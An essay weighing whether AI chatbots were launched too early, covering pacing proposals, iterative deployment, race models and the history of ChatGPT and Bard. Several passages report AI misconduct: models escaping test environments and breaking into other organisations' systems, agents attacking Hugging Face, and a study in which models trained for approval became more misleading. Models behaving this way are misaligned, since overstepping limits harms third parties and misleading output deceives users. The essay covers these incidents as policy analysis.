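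Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than a year ahead of Chinese ones. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can use up a significant part of one company's lead while giving the rest of the world almost no extra time. Investors did not seem to mind the delay, at least that day, when Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher.

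Others think Amodei's whole approach is too timid. Lifland wants companies to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China, because he expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström compared the September plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the slower speed in his comparison should have been 85.

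OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different kind of limit, in which developers agree not to pass certain levels of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help but worry that a developer could build a very capable model that scored poorly on the measure.

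### Slower release and slower progress

Hassabis mainly objects to when the public got the technology. He compares the industry's path with a scientific project that would have kept general systems in the laboratory for years. Amodei compares how fast the systems are improving with how fast safety research can advance. He leaves Anthropic's existing products on sale, and he dismissed the idea of a pause in 2023, so his position does little to support the view that ChatGPT came out too early.

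Slower progress at the frontier could even mean more commercial use of chatbots. In Larsen and Dean's worked example, a company cuts the share of its computing that goes to capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. Only one of Anthropic's measures, the pause in general releases, resembles what Hassabis wanted.

Keeping a model in the laboratory also protects people less than it once did. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta reported similar testing incidents. A later launch date would not have prevented these incidents, which is a good reason for Amodei's proposed law to cover training and internal use as well as release. Hassabis's fuller plan, in which scientists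 also build the systems more slowly, would do more to address the danger.

### Who should set the speed

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial rivalry makes AI more dangerous. But he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the leading company should not decide how fast everyone develops AI. Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI and preparing to sell shares, and Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf thinks every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, particularly by making rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses.

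Karpf is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit them because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf asks who would pay an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff, does similar work and earns perhaps a fifth as much. He expects many evaluators to apply for jobs at the company. He compares them instead to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. Huamani and Chan quote a written response to Amodei's essay from Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere. Gomez made the related point that a few powerful laboratories in one country would be writing the rules for everyone, with a waiver from competition law to protect them.

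The best answer to Karpf is to take the decision away from the companies, and the proposals in Amodei's November essay would largely do that by letting the government stop Anthropic from training a model. Passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) add that federal law should be a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Limits on the frontier are also an odd way to protect a lead, because they bind the leading company first, while weaker rivals can keep improving until they reach the same point.

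Karpf wrote before any of this appeared, but his objection still applies. Congress has not passed Amodei's principles, so for now Anthropic chooses the length of its own waiting period and can end the experiment when it likes.

Amodei also relies on what he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But he admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants much stronger precautions, thinks spreading safety practices doesn't justify that acceleration if even the best of them are still inadequate.

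### Haste and public backlash

People who want AI to advance quickly may also have a reason to slow down. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist John Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a furious public backlash and an overreaction from regulators. On this view, rushing slows AI down, whether or not Amodei's more extreme fears are justified. Rao (2026) makes a similar point in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

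Governments can impose delays at short notice, and these are hard for companies and their customers to plan around. Parekh notes that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

However, the White House settled for a voluntary accord after the hacking incidents, which Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Huamani and Chan that people do not tolerate airline crashes but "do tolerate significant AI failures". That tolerance may not last if an AI failure kills people, since fatal crashes led to the heavy regulation of air travel.

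## The case for early release

Defenders of early release doubt the assumption, shared by Hassabis and the critics, that models kept longer in the laboratory would have served people better. They compare what happened with a scenario in which companies built much the same models but kept them private for longer, and they give four reasons why the public would have been worse off. The reasons come from different people, and some conflict with each other.

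### Learning from public use

Iterative deployment means releasing successive systems to the public early and correcting the problems that appear in use. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* made the case for it in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's launch. The company argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so a laboratory that planned in isolation would prepare for the wrong problems. By releasing weaker versions first and watching how people used them, it could avoid having only "one shot to get it right". Society would also adapt better, because people could try the systems and governments could write rules while mistakes still did fairly little harm. Even Hassabis grants that millions of users find faults that in-house testing misses.

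The argument depends on AI improving gradually, as OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* made explicit in March 2025. OpenAI had once expected general intelligence to arrive suddenly, with systems going from solving toy problems to changing the world. If so, the only way to practise for that moment was to treat current systems more cautiously than seemed necessary. By 2025 OpenAI instead expected a series of steadily more useful systems, each a good guide to the next, and concluded that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It also thought that people's judgements of the ChatGPT launch had depended on which of these futures they expected.

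OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of its earlier, more cautious approach. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, accused the company of "rewriting history". Brundage has a point, because the staged release of GPT-2 was iterative deployment, even if it wasn't called that. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment.

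The disagreement matters because OpenAI paused to check before each expansion of GPT-2 but opened ChatGPT to everyone on a single day. A small improvement in capability can come with a very large increase in the number of people exposed to it. A company can also learn a lot from a limited release, as GitHub could with its preview of Copilot. The Decoder also pointed out that OpenAI's 2025 view of safety fits its commercial strategy well.

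The weakest premise of the case for early release is that AI progress will be gradual. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects that AI has already changed abruptly more than once. OpenAI's own chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), predicts in *An Alien Mind* that the jumps since 2023 will be followed over the next few years by "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude". After a jump of that size, the faults that users found in the old model may be a poor guide to the faults of the new one.

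### What OpenAI believes after 2026

OpenAI has not given up iterative deployment. Its *Ten years* called the policy one of the company's best decisions, though "quite controversial at the time". In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Altman told a podcaster that "society and the model will evolve together", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

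However, OpenAI has changed what it means by deployment. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that only OpenAI's staff could use, and they noticed unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access. The company said this "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. This is good evidence for trying a model out under supervision, but it doesn't show that the public has to take part. The attack on Hugging Face also came mainly from what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes as an internal-only research model, so a public launch could not have exposed the fault in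 time.

OpenAI has since asked for more proof of safety in advance:

- On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave a model the company's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release it, with stronger safeguards.
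- On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documents would become "safety cases", the structured arguments from evidence that other safety-critical industries use.
- On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

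*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the November proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. OpenAI did report one act of restraint that interrupted its own work. In September it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sealed test environment.

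So OpenAI still releases models and expects to learn from their use, but for the most capable ones it now also wants evidence before release. It had allowed for this in its 2023 statement, where it said it would change its plans if the harms of deployment, such as helping malicious people or "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits, though it did not say how it would decide when they had. The change does not prove that the launches of 2022 and 2023 were mistakes, because learning from release may suit less capable models much better than ones that can break into computers.

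### What would anyone have done with the time?

Amodei defends the early years on different grounds. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the difficulty was always "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the day could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for safety researchers.

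He assumes that the most important risks come from capable, autonomous systems, and that researchers need such systems to study those risks. OpenAI's experience supports the second assumption. It said in 2023 that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Pachocki gives the example of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers look for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI saw its first convincing results with such reasoning models in mid-2023. If it had stopped training a few months earlier, its safety researchers would have had no reasoning to monitor.

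Another argument for early release is that a slowdown should be saved for when it is most useful. Slowing down uses up a company's lead over its rivals and a government's patience, and both are limited. Pausing for a year to study GPT-4 might have left less room for delay in 2026, when the models are more dangerous and researchers can learn more from studying them.

But Amodei is answering people who wanted to stop the development of stronger models. Delaying only ChatGPT's release would have given OpenAI time to measure how often it invented legal precedents, or to let teachers try it before their students did. OpenAI didn't need a stronger model to study such faults, because the models of 2022 already had them.

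Extra time could also have gone into building institutions. In a 2023 statement, OpenAI listed several it thought necessary: independent audits before release, public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model, and perhaps outside review before training began and an agreed limit on the growth of computing. Much of this reappears in Amodei's 2026 proposals. Auditors starting in 2023 would have practised on less alarming models, but they might have been ready by the time more alarming ones arrived. Amodei also wants the public to have more time to deliberate now, and it had little time in 2023 either.

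His argument is also a problem for iterative deployment. If the models of 2023 were too primitive for laboratory researchers to learn about today's gravest risks from them, it is hard to see how anyone could have learned about those risks from public use of the same models. A defender of early release can accept this and make a smaller claim, that public use reveals how people misuse a product, which mistakes annoy or hurt them and how institutions react. That knowledge is valuable, but it is little help in predicting whether a swarm of agents will obey its instructions.

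### Does waiting store up a bigger jump?

An overhang is computing power and better methods that developers could use to build a more capable model but have not yet used. A delay could let the overhang grow, so that progress resumes with a leap. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI reported that many of its staff thought it safest for artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and improve slowly afterwards, partly because an early arrival would leave less of a "compute overhang".

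Suppose the computing power available for training doubles every year. A developer that trains a model each year uses twice as much computing power each time. If it instead waits three years and then uses everything available, its next model uses eight times as much as its last, and any improvement in methods makes the jump larger still. Both schedules lead to the same model, but if the developer waits, nobody will have had any experience with the two models in between.

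That example concerns a pause in training. If a company keeps training and only withholds its models, it leaves no computing power idle and its staff see every stage, but the public sees a sudden jump in capability when a model is released. Something like this happened in 2022. Google had kept its chatbot, LaMDA, from the public for years, and most people first encountered a capable chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Society might have adjusted more comfortably if Google had released LaMDA in 2020 and improved it publicly.

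The argument's weakest assumption is that chips and methods would have kept improving at the same rate without early release. Companies buy chips with money from customers and from investors who hope for customers. Altman describes OpenAI as "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small" and wants to cut the cost of computing sharply. Pachocki adds that progress in methods tends to follow access to computing power. Without chatbots on sale, companies would probably have bought fewer AI chips and found fewer ways to use them well. If waiting had cut the yearly growth in the example from 100 per cent to 26 per cent, a three-year delay would have produced a twofold step, no bigger than the usual one.

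The danger of waiting is greatest in a short, industry-wide pause that everyone expects to end, because companies would keep building data centres in the meantime. If only one company holds back, its rivals' customers still see the intermediate models, and a long industry-wide pause reduces demand for chips. Some of the pacing proposals of 2026 carry this risk. Larsen and Dean's cap, for example, would move computing power from research to serving customers, and a company could move it back on the day the cap ended.

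### The price of a year's delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later. Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable half a century ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. On that view, a year's delay would mean that people die of diseases AI could have cured.

Releasing a technology a year late can lose benefits equal to those of its most productive year, rather than its first. For example, a technology might bring benefits worth 1 in its first year, 2 in its second and so on up to 10 in its tenth, for a total of 55. If it arrives a year late and then follows the same course, the total by the end of the original tenth year is 45, which is 10 less.

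Amodei nevertheless wants to slow down, which is consistent with his claims about cures. Suppose a technology would bring equal benefits every year for a century unless a catastrophe ended them at the start. Waiting a year would lose one year's benefits, or 1% of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point, even before counting the harm the catastrophe itself would do. People who fear strong AI can therefore accept everything Amodei says about cures and still ask for more time. This argument helps critics of weak AI much less, because a chatbot's invented citation does not end the technology's benefits. They have to weigh ordinary harms against ordinary gains.

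The main flaw in the argument is treating every kind of delay alike. Most of the lives in Amodei's example depend on medical research, and AlphaFold reached scientists without a chatbot. Launching ChatGPT later would have delayed cures only indirectly, by leaving laboratories with less money for computing. The delay would have mattered more for uses that benefit ordinary people directly, such as writing a program or having a medical letter explained.

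Pachocki considers defence the best reason for building much smarter models quickly. He writes that developers have a "narrow window" in which to use the best models to secure critical systems before attackers have equally good ones. That is a strong reason to give a new model to the people who run power grids and maintain widely used software, but a weaker reason to give it to everyone on the same day, since attackers would get it too.

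In mid-2026, the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because the model could find flaws in software. OpenAI agreed but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", the German broadcaster DW reported. Amodei likewise rejects a full stop to AI development, partly because it would mean losing the benefits, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

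### The "normal technology" view

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have worked together at Princeton University, think both sides overstate the importance of release dates. They regard AI as a "normal technology", whose effects arrive only as fast as people and organisations adopt it. A business has to fit a model into its existing products and routines and train its staff to use it well. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to take a decade or more, however fast the models improved.

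Their account of the first two years after ChatGPT supports part of the critics' case. People found so many unexpected uses for the chatbot that developers got carried away and mistook demonstrations for products. OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on models and neglected the work of making them useful. OpenAI took six months to release a ChatGPT app for iPhone and eight to release one for Android. Google and Microsoft made the opposite mistake and hurriedly added AI to everything they sold without asking which products it would improve. Because people were offered a raw model, bad actors were over-represented among the early users, as they had more reason than most to work out how to adapt it.

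A product differs from a demonstration mostly in how reliable it has to be. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a travel agent that books the right destination 90 per cent of the time. It can do the job, but no customer would put up with it. The problem gets worse in longer tasks. A system that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a ten-step job correctly only about 35 per cent of the time. Errors are acceptable in fraud detection, where a system only has to beat the method it replaces, but people expect consumer software to work every time.

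Repeated attempts can close some of the gap, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor treat cost and accuracy as connected. Three independent attempts at a task with a 90 per cent success rate will include at least one success 99.9 per cent of the time. The price of a given level of ability had fallen more than a hundredfold in the 18 months before they wrote, so repeated attempts were becoming affordable. They help only where there is a way to identify the right answer, such as running tests on code. A traveller who wants advice has no such test. This helps to explain why models became dependable in programming earlier than in many other jobs. By late 2026 they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the forecast of slow progress on reliability now looks too pessimistic for programming.

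The diagnosis does not support Hassabis's remedy. Google could not have learned which of its products needed AI from more years in the laboratory, because that depends on customers and their work. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the early launches lacked the stage between research and tool, in which a company picks a particular job, designs the product around the model's mistakes and tests it with the people who will use it. Companies could have done that with the models they had, and the public would have lost little in the meantime, since the models could not be of much use in those jobs until somebody had done this work.

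OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the normal-technology view as one of two schools of thought and broadly applies it to the models then in use, which OpenAI thought "should diffuse everywhere". Adoption has been quick if measured by how many people use ChatGPT. But opening a chat window is far easier than reorganising a hospital or a court, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the reorganising to be slow.

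Their view applies least well to AI that helps build better AI. If a model can speed up research at Anthropic, only Anthropic has to adopt it, and the company already has the chips, the staff and a strong incentive to do so.

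## Why competing firms may launch too soon, in theory

A company may release a product early because it expects early use to do good. It may also release a product earlier than it otherwise would because it fears that a rival will release one first, which is called pre-emption.

### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms are developing similar products for a market worth 100. If they launch together, each gets 50. If one launches first, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each firm can test its product before launching or launch it untested. An untested launch costs the firm 10, for instance in repairs and lost reputation, and costs outsiders 30.

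| | Firm B waits | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A waits | A gets 50, B gets 50, outsiders lose nothing | A gets 20, B gets 70, outsiders lose 30 |
| Firm A rushes | A gets 70, B gets 20, outsiders lose 30 | A gets 40, B gets 40, outsiders lose 60 |

Firm A earns more by rushing, whatever B does. If B waits, A earns 70 by rushing and 50 by waiting. If B rushes, A earns 40 by rushing and 20 by waiting. B faces the same choice, so both rush and earn 40 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had waited. A firm that would prefer to wait and test its product would still earn 20 less if it did so alone.

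This outcome depends on how much the first mover gains. Going first brings in 30 more than an even split and costs 10. If the first mover's share fell below 60, the gain would be less than the cost, and both firms would wait.

The incentive also reverses if firms must pay for the harm to outsiders. An untested launch would then cost a firm 40. The firm would earn 40 by rushing and 50 by waiting if its rival waited, or 10 by rushing and 20 by waiting if its rival rushed. Firms would not have to pay for all the harm, since any charge above 20 would be enough. Whether the law could impose such a charge on AI companies is a separate question.

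Pre-emption can still cause a launch that is good for the public. When both firms rush, they lose 20 between them and outsiders lose 60, but people can use the products sooner. Society gains from waiting only if that earlier use is worth less than the total loss of 80.

### Races to be first

Real firms can also choose how long to test. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) studies rivals who make breakthroughs in secret and then decide how long to develop them before going public. The longer they wait, the better the result, but whoever discloses second gets nothing. One example is a software company deciding whether to launch an application now or remove its bugs first.

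Roughly speaking, a firm in this position weighs how fast its product is gaining value against how likely a rival is to launch first. If another month of work would make the product 5 per cent more valuable, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival will launch during that month, the firm should launch now. When breakthroughs become more frequent, a rival is more likely to be close behind, so firms spend less time on development. They wait longer if extra development becomes more rewarding. More capable researchers also develop their ideas for longer than their weaker opponents do.

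Two of the assumptions fit chatbots badly. The runner-up in a software market usually keeps some customers, which weakens the incentive to rush. Each player in the model can also disclose only once, whereas a company can correct a chatbot after launch. Being able to make corrections reduces the harm to the firm from launching early, which makes an early launch more tempting.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race for a far bigger prize, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works properly. If it does not, the result is a disaster, which every team regards as a total loss.

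How far teams cut safety depends partly on "enmity", or how much they mind losing. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

where n is the number of teams, e is enmity, and µ is the range over which capability varies. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners, and once µ reaches e × n the risk is zero. With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity reduces those figures to zero and 60 per cent.

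If the two teams at full enmity learn their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a weak team now knows that its best hope is to take chances. This finding is compatible with calls from critics such as the AI Now Institute for AI companies to be more open, because outsiders could examine a finished model for faults without rivals learning how close its maker is to the next one.

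Charging firms for harm solved the problem in the two-firm example, but it would do little here because every team already counts a disaster as a total loss. Armstrong and colleagues instead favour building trust and merging teams, which is close to the joint scientific project that Hassabis wanted. Their model fits the race towards superintelligence better than the market for chatbots, because ChatGPT's launch did not end the competition and a chatbot's failures mostly hurt people other than its maker.

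### Haste without a rival

A firm can also launch too early when it has no competitor. If every year of use earns money, a firm that bears only part of the harm has a reason to launch at once. This differs from the two-firm example, where a firm on its own would wait because the market would still be worth 100 later and testing would save it 10.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built a model of this kind. Each sector of an economy has one firm, which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back to the old one. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using ChatGPT even after it became clear that it harmed learning.

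The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, because every year without a disaster makes one less likely. One worked example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster lies ahead and assumes that, if one does, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 uneventful years, the chance has fallen to about 8 per cent. A disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

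If it grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also places more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of the total. When the possible damage is small compared with the benefits, faster growth justifies faster adoption instead.

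Firms in this model adopt too early because they ignore some of the damage, and they may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to use it. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the sectors where it is most dangerous until the risk had fallen.

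The 40- and 60-year figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the inputs are hugely uncertain. They also concede that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse. The model supports a slower spread of AI through the economy, especially into uses that are hard to undo, but it doesn't include a separate decision about when to release a chatbot.

### When early use is best

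Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about dangers over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which people discover harms only through use. This is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. In his model, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted the technology.

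Suppose, for illustration, that a technology brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does damage of 30 in each. Using it everywhere in the first period has an expected value of −0.5, so a cautious regulator would refuse. But doing so also reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. If society can then withdraw a harmful technology, the second period has an expected value of 6.5, bringing the total to 6. The best course is therefore to adopt it everywhere immediately, despite the expected loss in the first period.

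If society cannot withdraw the technology, adopting it everywhere loses 1 on average. The best course is then to adopt it in about half of its possible uses, which gains about 1. More generally, Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still want some early use to learn from it.

The case for a full launch relies heavily on the assumption that the chance of detecting a harm rises in proportion to use. Suppose a trial covering a tenth of the uses would reveal a harm nine times out of ten. The expected gain would be about 5.8 if society could reverse the adoption, nearly as much as from a full launch. If society could not reverse it, the expected gain would be about 5.1, roughly five times the gain from adopting the technology in half its uses. If limited trials are that informative, Gans's reasoning favours staged release over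 releasing a product to everyone at once.

Gans thinks that testing before release works for products that behave in the laboratory much as they do in the world, such as drugs and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. His example is also education, where AI might discourage students at first but later give them new ways to learn. Schools are a hard case for both sides because the harm may appear only with wide use and be difficult to reverse by then.

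### Evidence from protein research

These theories are difficult to test on AI companies because nobody can observe how long a company would have waited without rivals. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biology, where both speed and quality are recorded. Structural biologists compete to work out the shapes of proteins, which AlphaFold was later built to predict, and deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive calculates or checks several measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data, so scientists cannot inflate their own scores.

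Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its protein. They estimated each project's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, based on facts known beforehand, such as the organism and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of potential with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were about 60 per cent more likely to involve a race between teams, though only roughly one in ten of them did. Scientists also finished these projects more than two months sooner. The average project took about 21 months from collecting the data to depositing the structure. The structures from the more promising projects were much lower in quality, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

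Even if important proteins are harder to work on, that does not seem to fully explain the lower quality. Allowing for the size of the molecules barely changed the result. Hill and Stein also compared publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should have fallen just as steeply with potential in those groups, but it fell less. In a separate survey experiment, scientists from several fields said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks on a project described as very competitive.

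The prize for winning these races is modest. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of Northwestern University's business school, the team that comes second gets 21 per cent fewer citations and is nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal. If citations were the market in the two-firm example, the winner would have only about 56 per cent of it, too little to make a firm skip testing altogether. But scientists can take smaller shortcuts, such as skipping one check or saving a week, and even a modest prize can make those worthwhile.

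Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but at greater cost than if the first team had taken more care. They usually ran a new experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

The study is good evidence that competition can make skilled people hurry and do worse work, even when they are competing for credit rather than investors' money. It is weaker evidence about chatbots. A company can often correct software more cheaply than a biologist can repeat an experiment, but a faulty chatbot can harm many more people before its maker corrects it.

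### Competing for an audience

Competition may also change how a product behaves, whatever its launch date. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 different people who read pairs of messages and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the audience had thought of each message.

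The table gives results for that second version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged which messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
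| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist campaign language and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Across the five kinds of harm, results worsened in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was Llama on social media, which became more popular and more accurate. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

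Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and both models are far weaker than the frontier models of late 2026. The training also rewarded only approval, whereas a company can reward accuracy as well. Even so, the experiment suggests a harm that the two-firm example leaves out. In that example, firms harm outsiders only by skipping tests, so a firm that waits does no harm. If competition for users also rewards misleading answers, a company could have a reason to sell a product that misleads people however long it tested it.

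## What competition did to launches and testing since 2022

Testing whether competition made companies launch earlier requires comparing each launch date with the date the company would have chosen without rivals. Nobody recorded those dates, so the evidence comes from staff, company documents and changes in a company's behaviour after a rival acted.

### ChatGPT and a false rumour

In the autumn of 2022 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 when its leaders heard that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, was about to release a chatbot. By Hao's account, they decided to release one first and launched ChatGPT within about two weeks by adding a chat interface to an existing model, GPT-3.5. The rumour was false. Anthropic had a chatbot but had decided not to release it yet.

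Hao relies on people who worked at OpenAI. She and Charlie Warzel had told much of the story in The Atlantic in November 2023, citing three people who remembered an order to launch within weeks. Some employees were uneasy because OpenAI had not finished its tools for monitoring how people used its products, while others thought GPT-3.5 had already been tested enough. Willison (2023) quotes the article's description of the launch, which was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Those who knew about it bet on how many people would use the product in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

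In February 2023, OpenAI's executives gave Forbes a different explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes. They had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on products for particular fields. They revived it in November because those products had not caught on inside the company and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that none of them had thought the chatbot was really useful.

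The two accounts are compatible. The failure of the other products could explain why OpenAI returned to the chatbot, and the rumour could explain the hurry. Forbes's source was a named executive, who had little reason to describe a panic about a competitor. Hao's several sources were anonymous and spoke after the event. In both accounts, OpenAI was reacting to what other companies were doing, and no investor asked for a launch.

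The rumour probably brought ChatGPT's launch forward by months at most. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, and would presumably have offered a chatbot with it anyway. Character.AI, founded by Google's two chatbot researchers, had already opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. The betting pool also suggests that OpenAI did not plan the launch to reach the mass market. Altman's announcement called ChatGPT "very much a research release", and it became a mass-market product a few days later.

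Secrecy made this mistake possible. OpenAI did not know that Anthropic was holding back, so Anthropic's restraint could not reassure OpenAI or give it a reason to wait too.

### Galactica, Bard and Bing

Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Meta withdrew the public demonstration of its language model Galactica after three days of criticism. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained publicly about the critics, but the demonstration stayed offline. There is no good evidence that rivalry influenced Galactica's launch or withdrawal. The case is useful mainly as a contrast with ChatGPT, which OpenAI kept online even though it also invented facts.

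Google's behaviour changed most clearly. It had kept LaMDA from the public for years, but in December 2022 the New York Times reported that managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. A month later the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept and create a faster route through its fairness and ethics reviews. That presentation is better evidence than a former employee's memory because managers wrote it at the time and for their own use.

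Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented its own. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April, Bloomberg reported that some employees had begged Google not to launch Bard and that the head of its AI ethics reviews had overruled her staff's assessment that it was not ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed the list to senior managers, who approved a limited experiment. Google had opened Bard gradually, through a waiting list in two countries.

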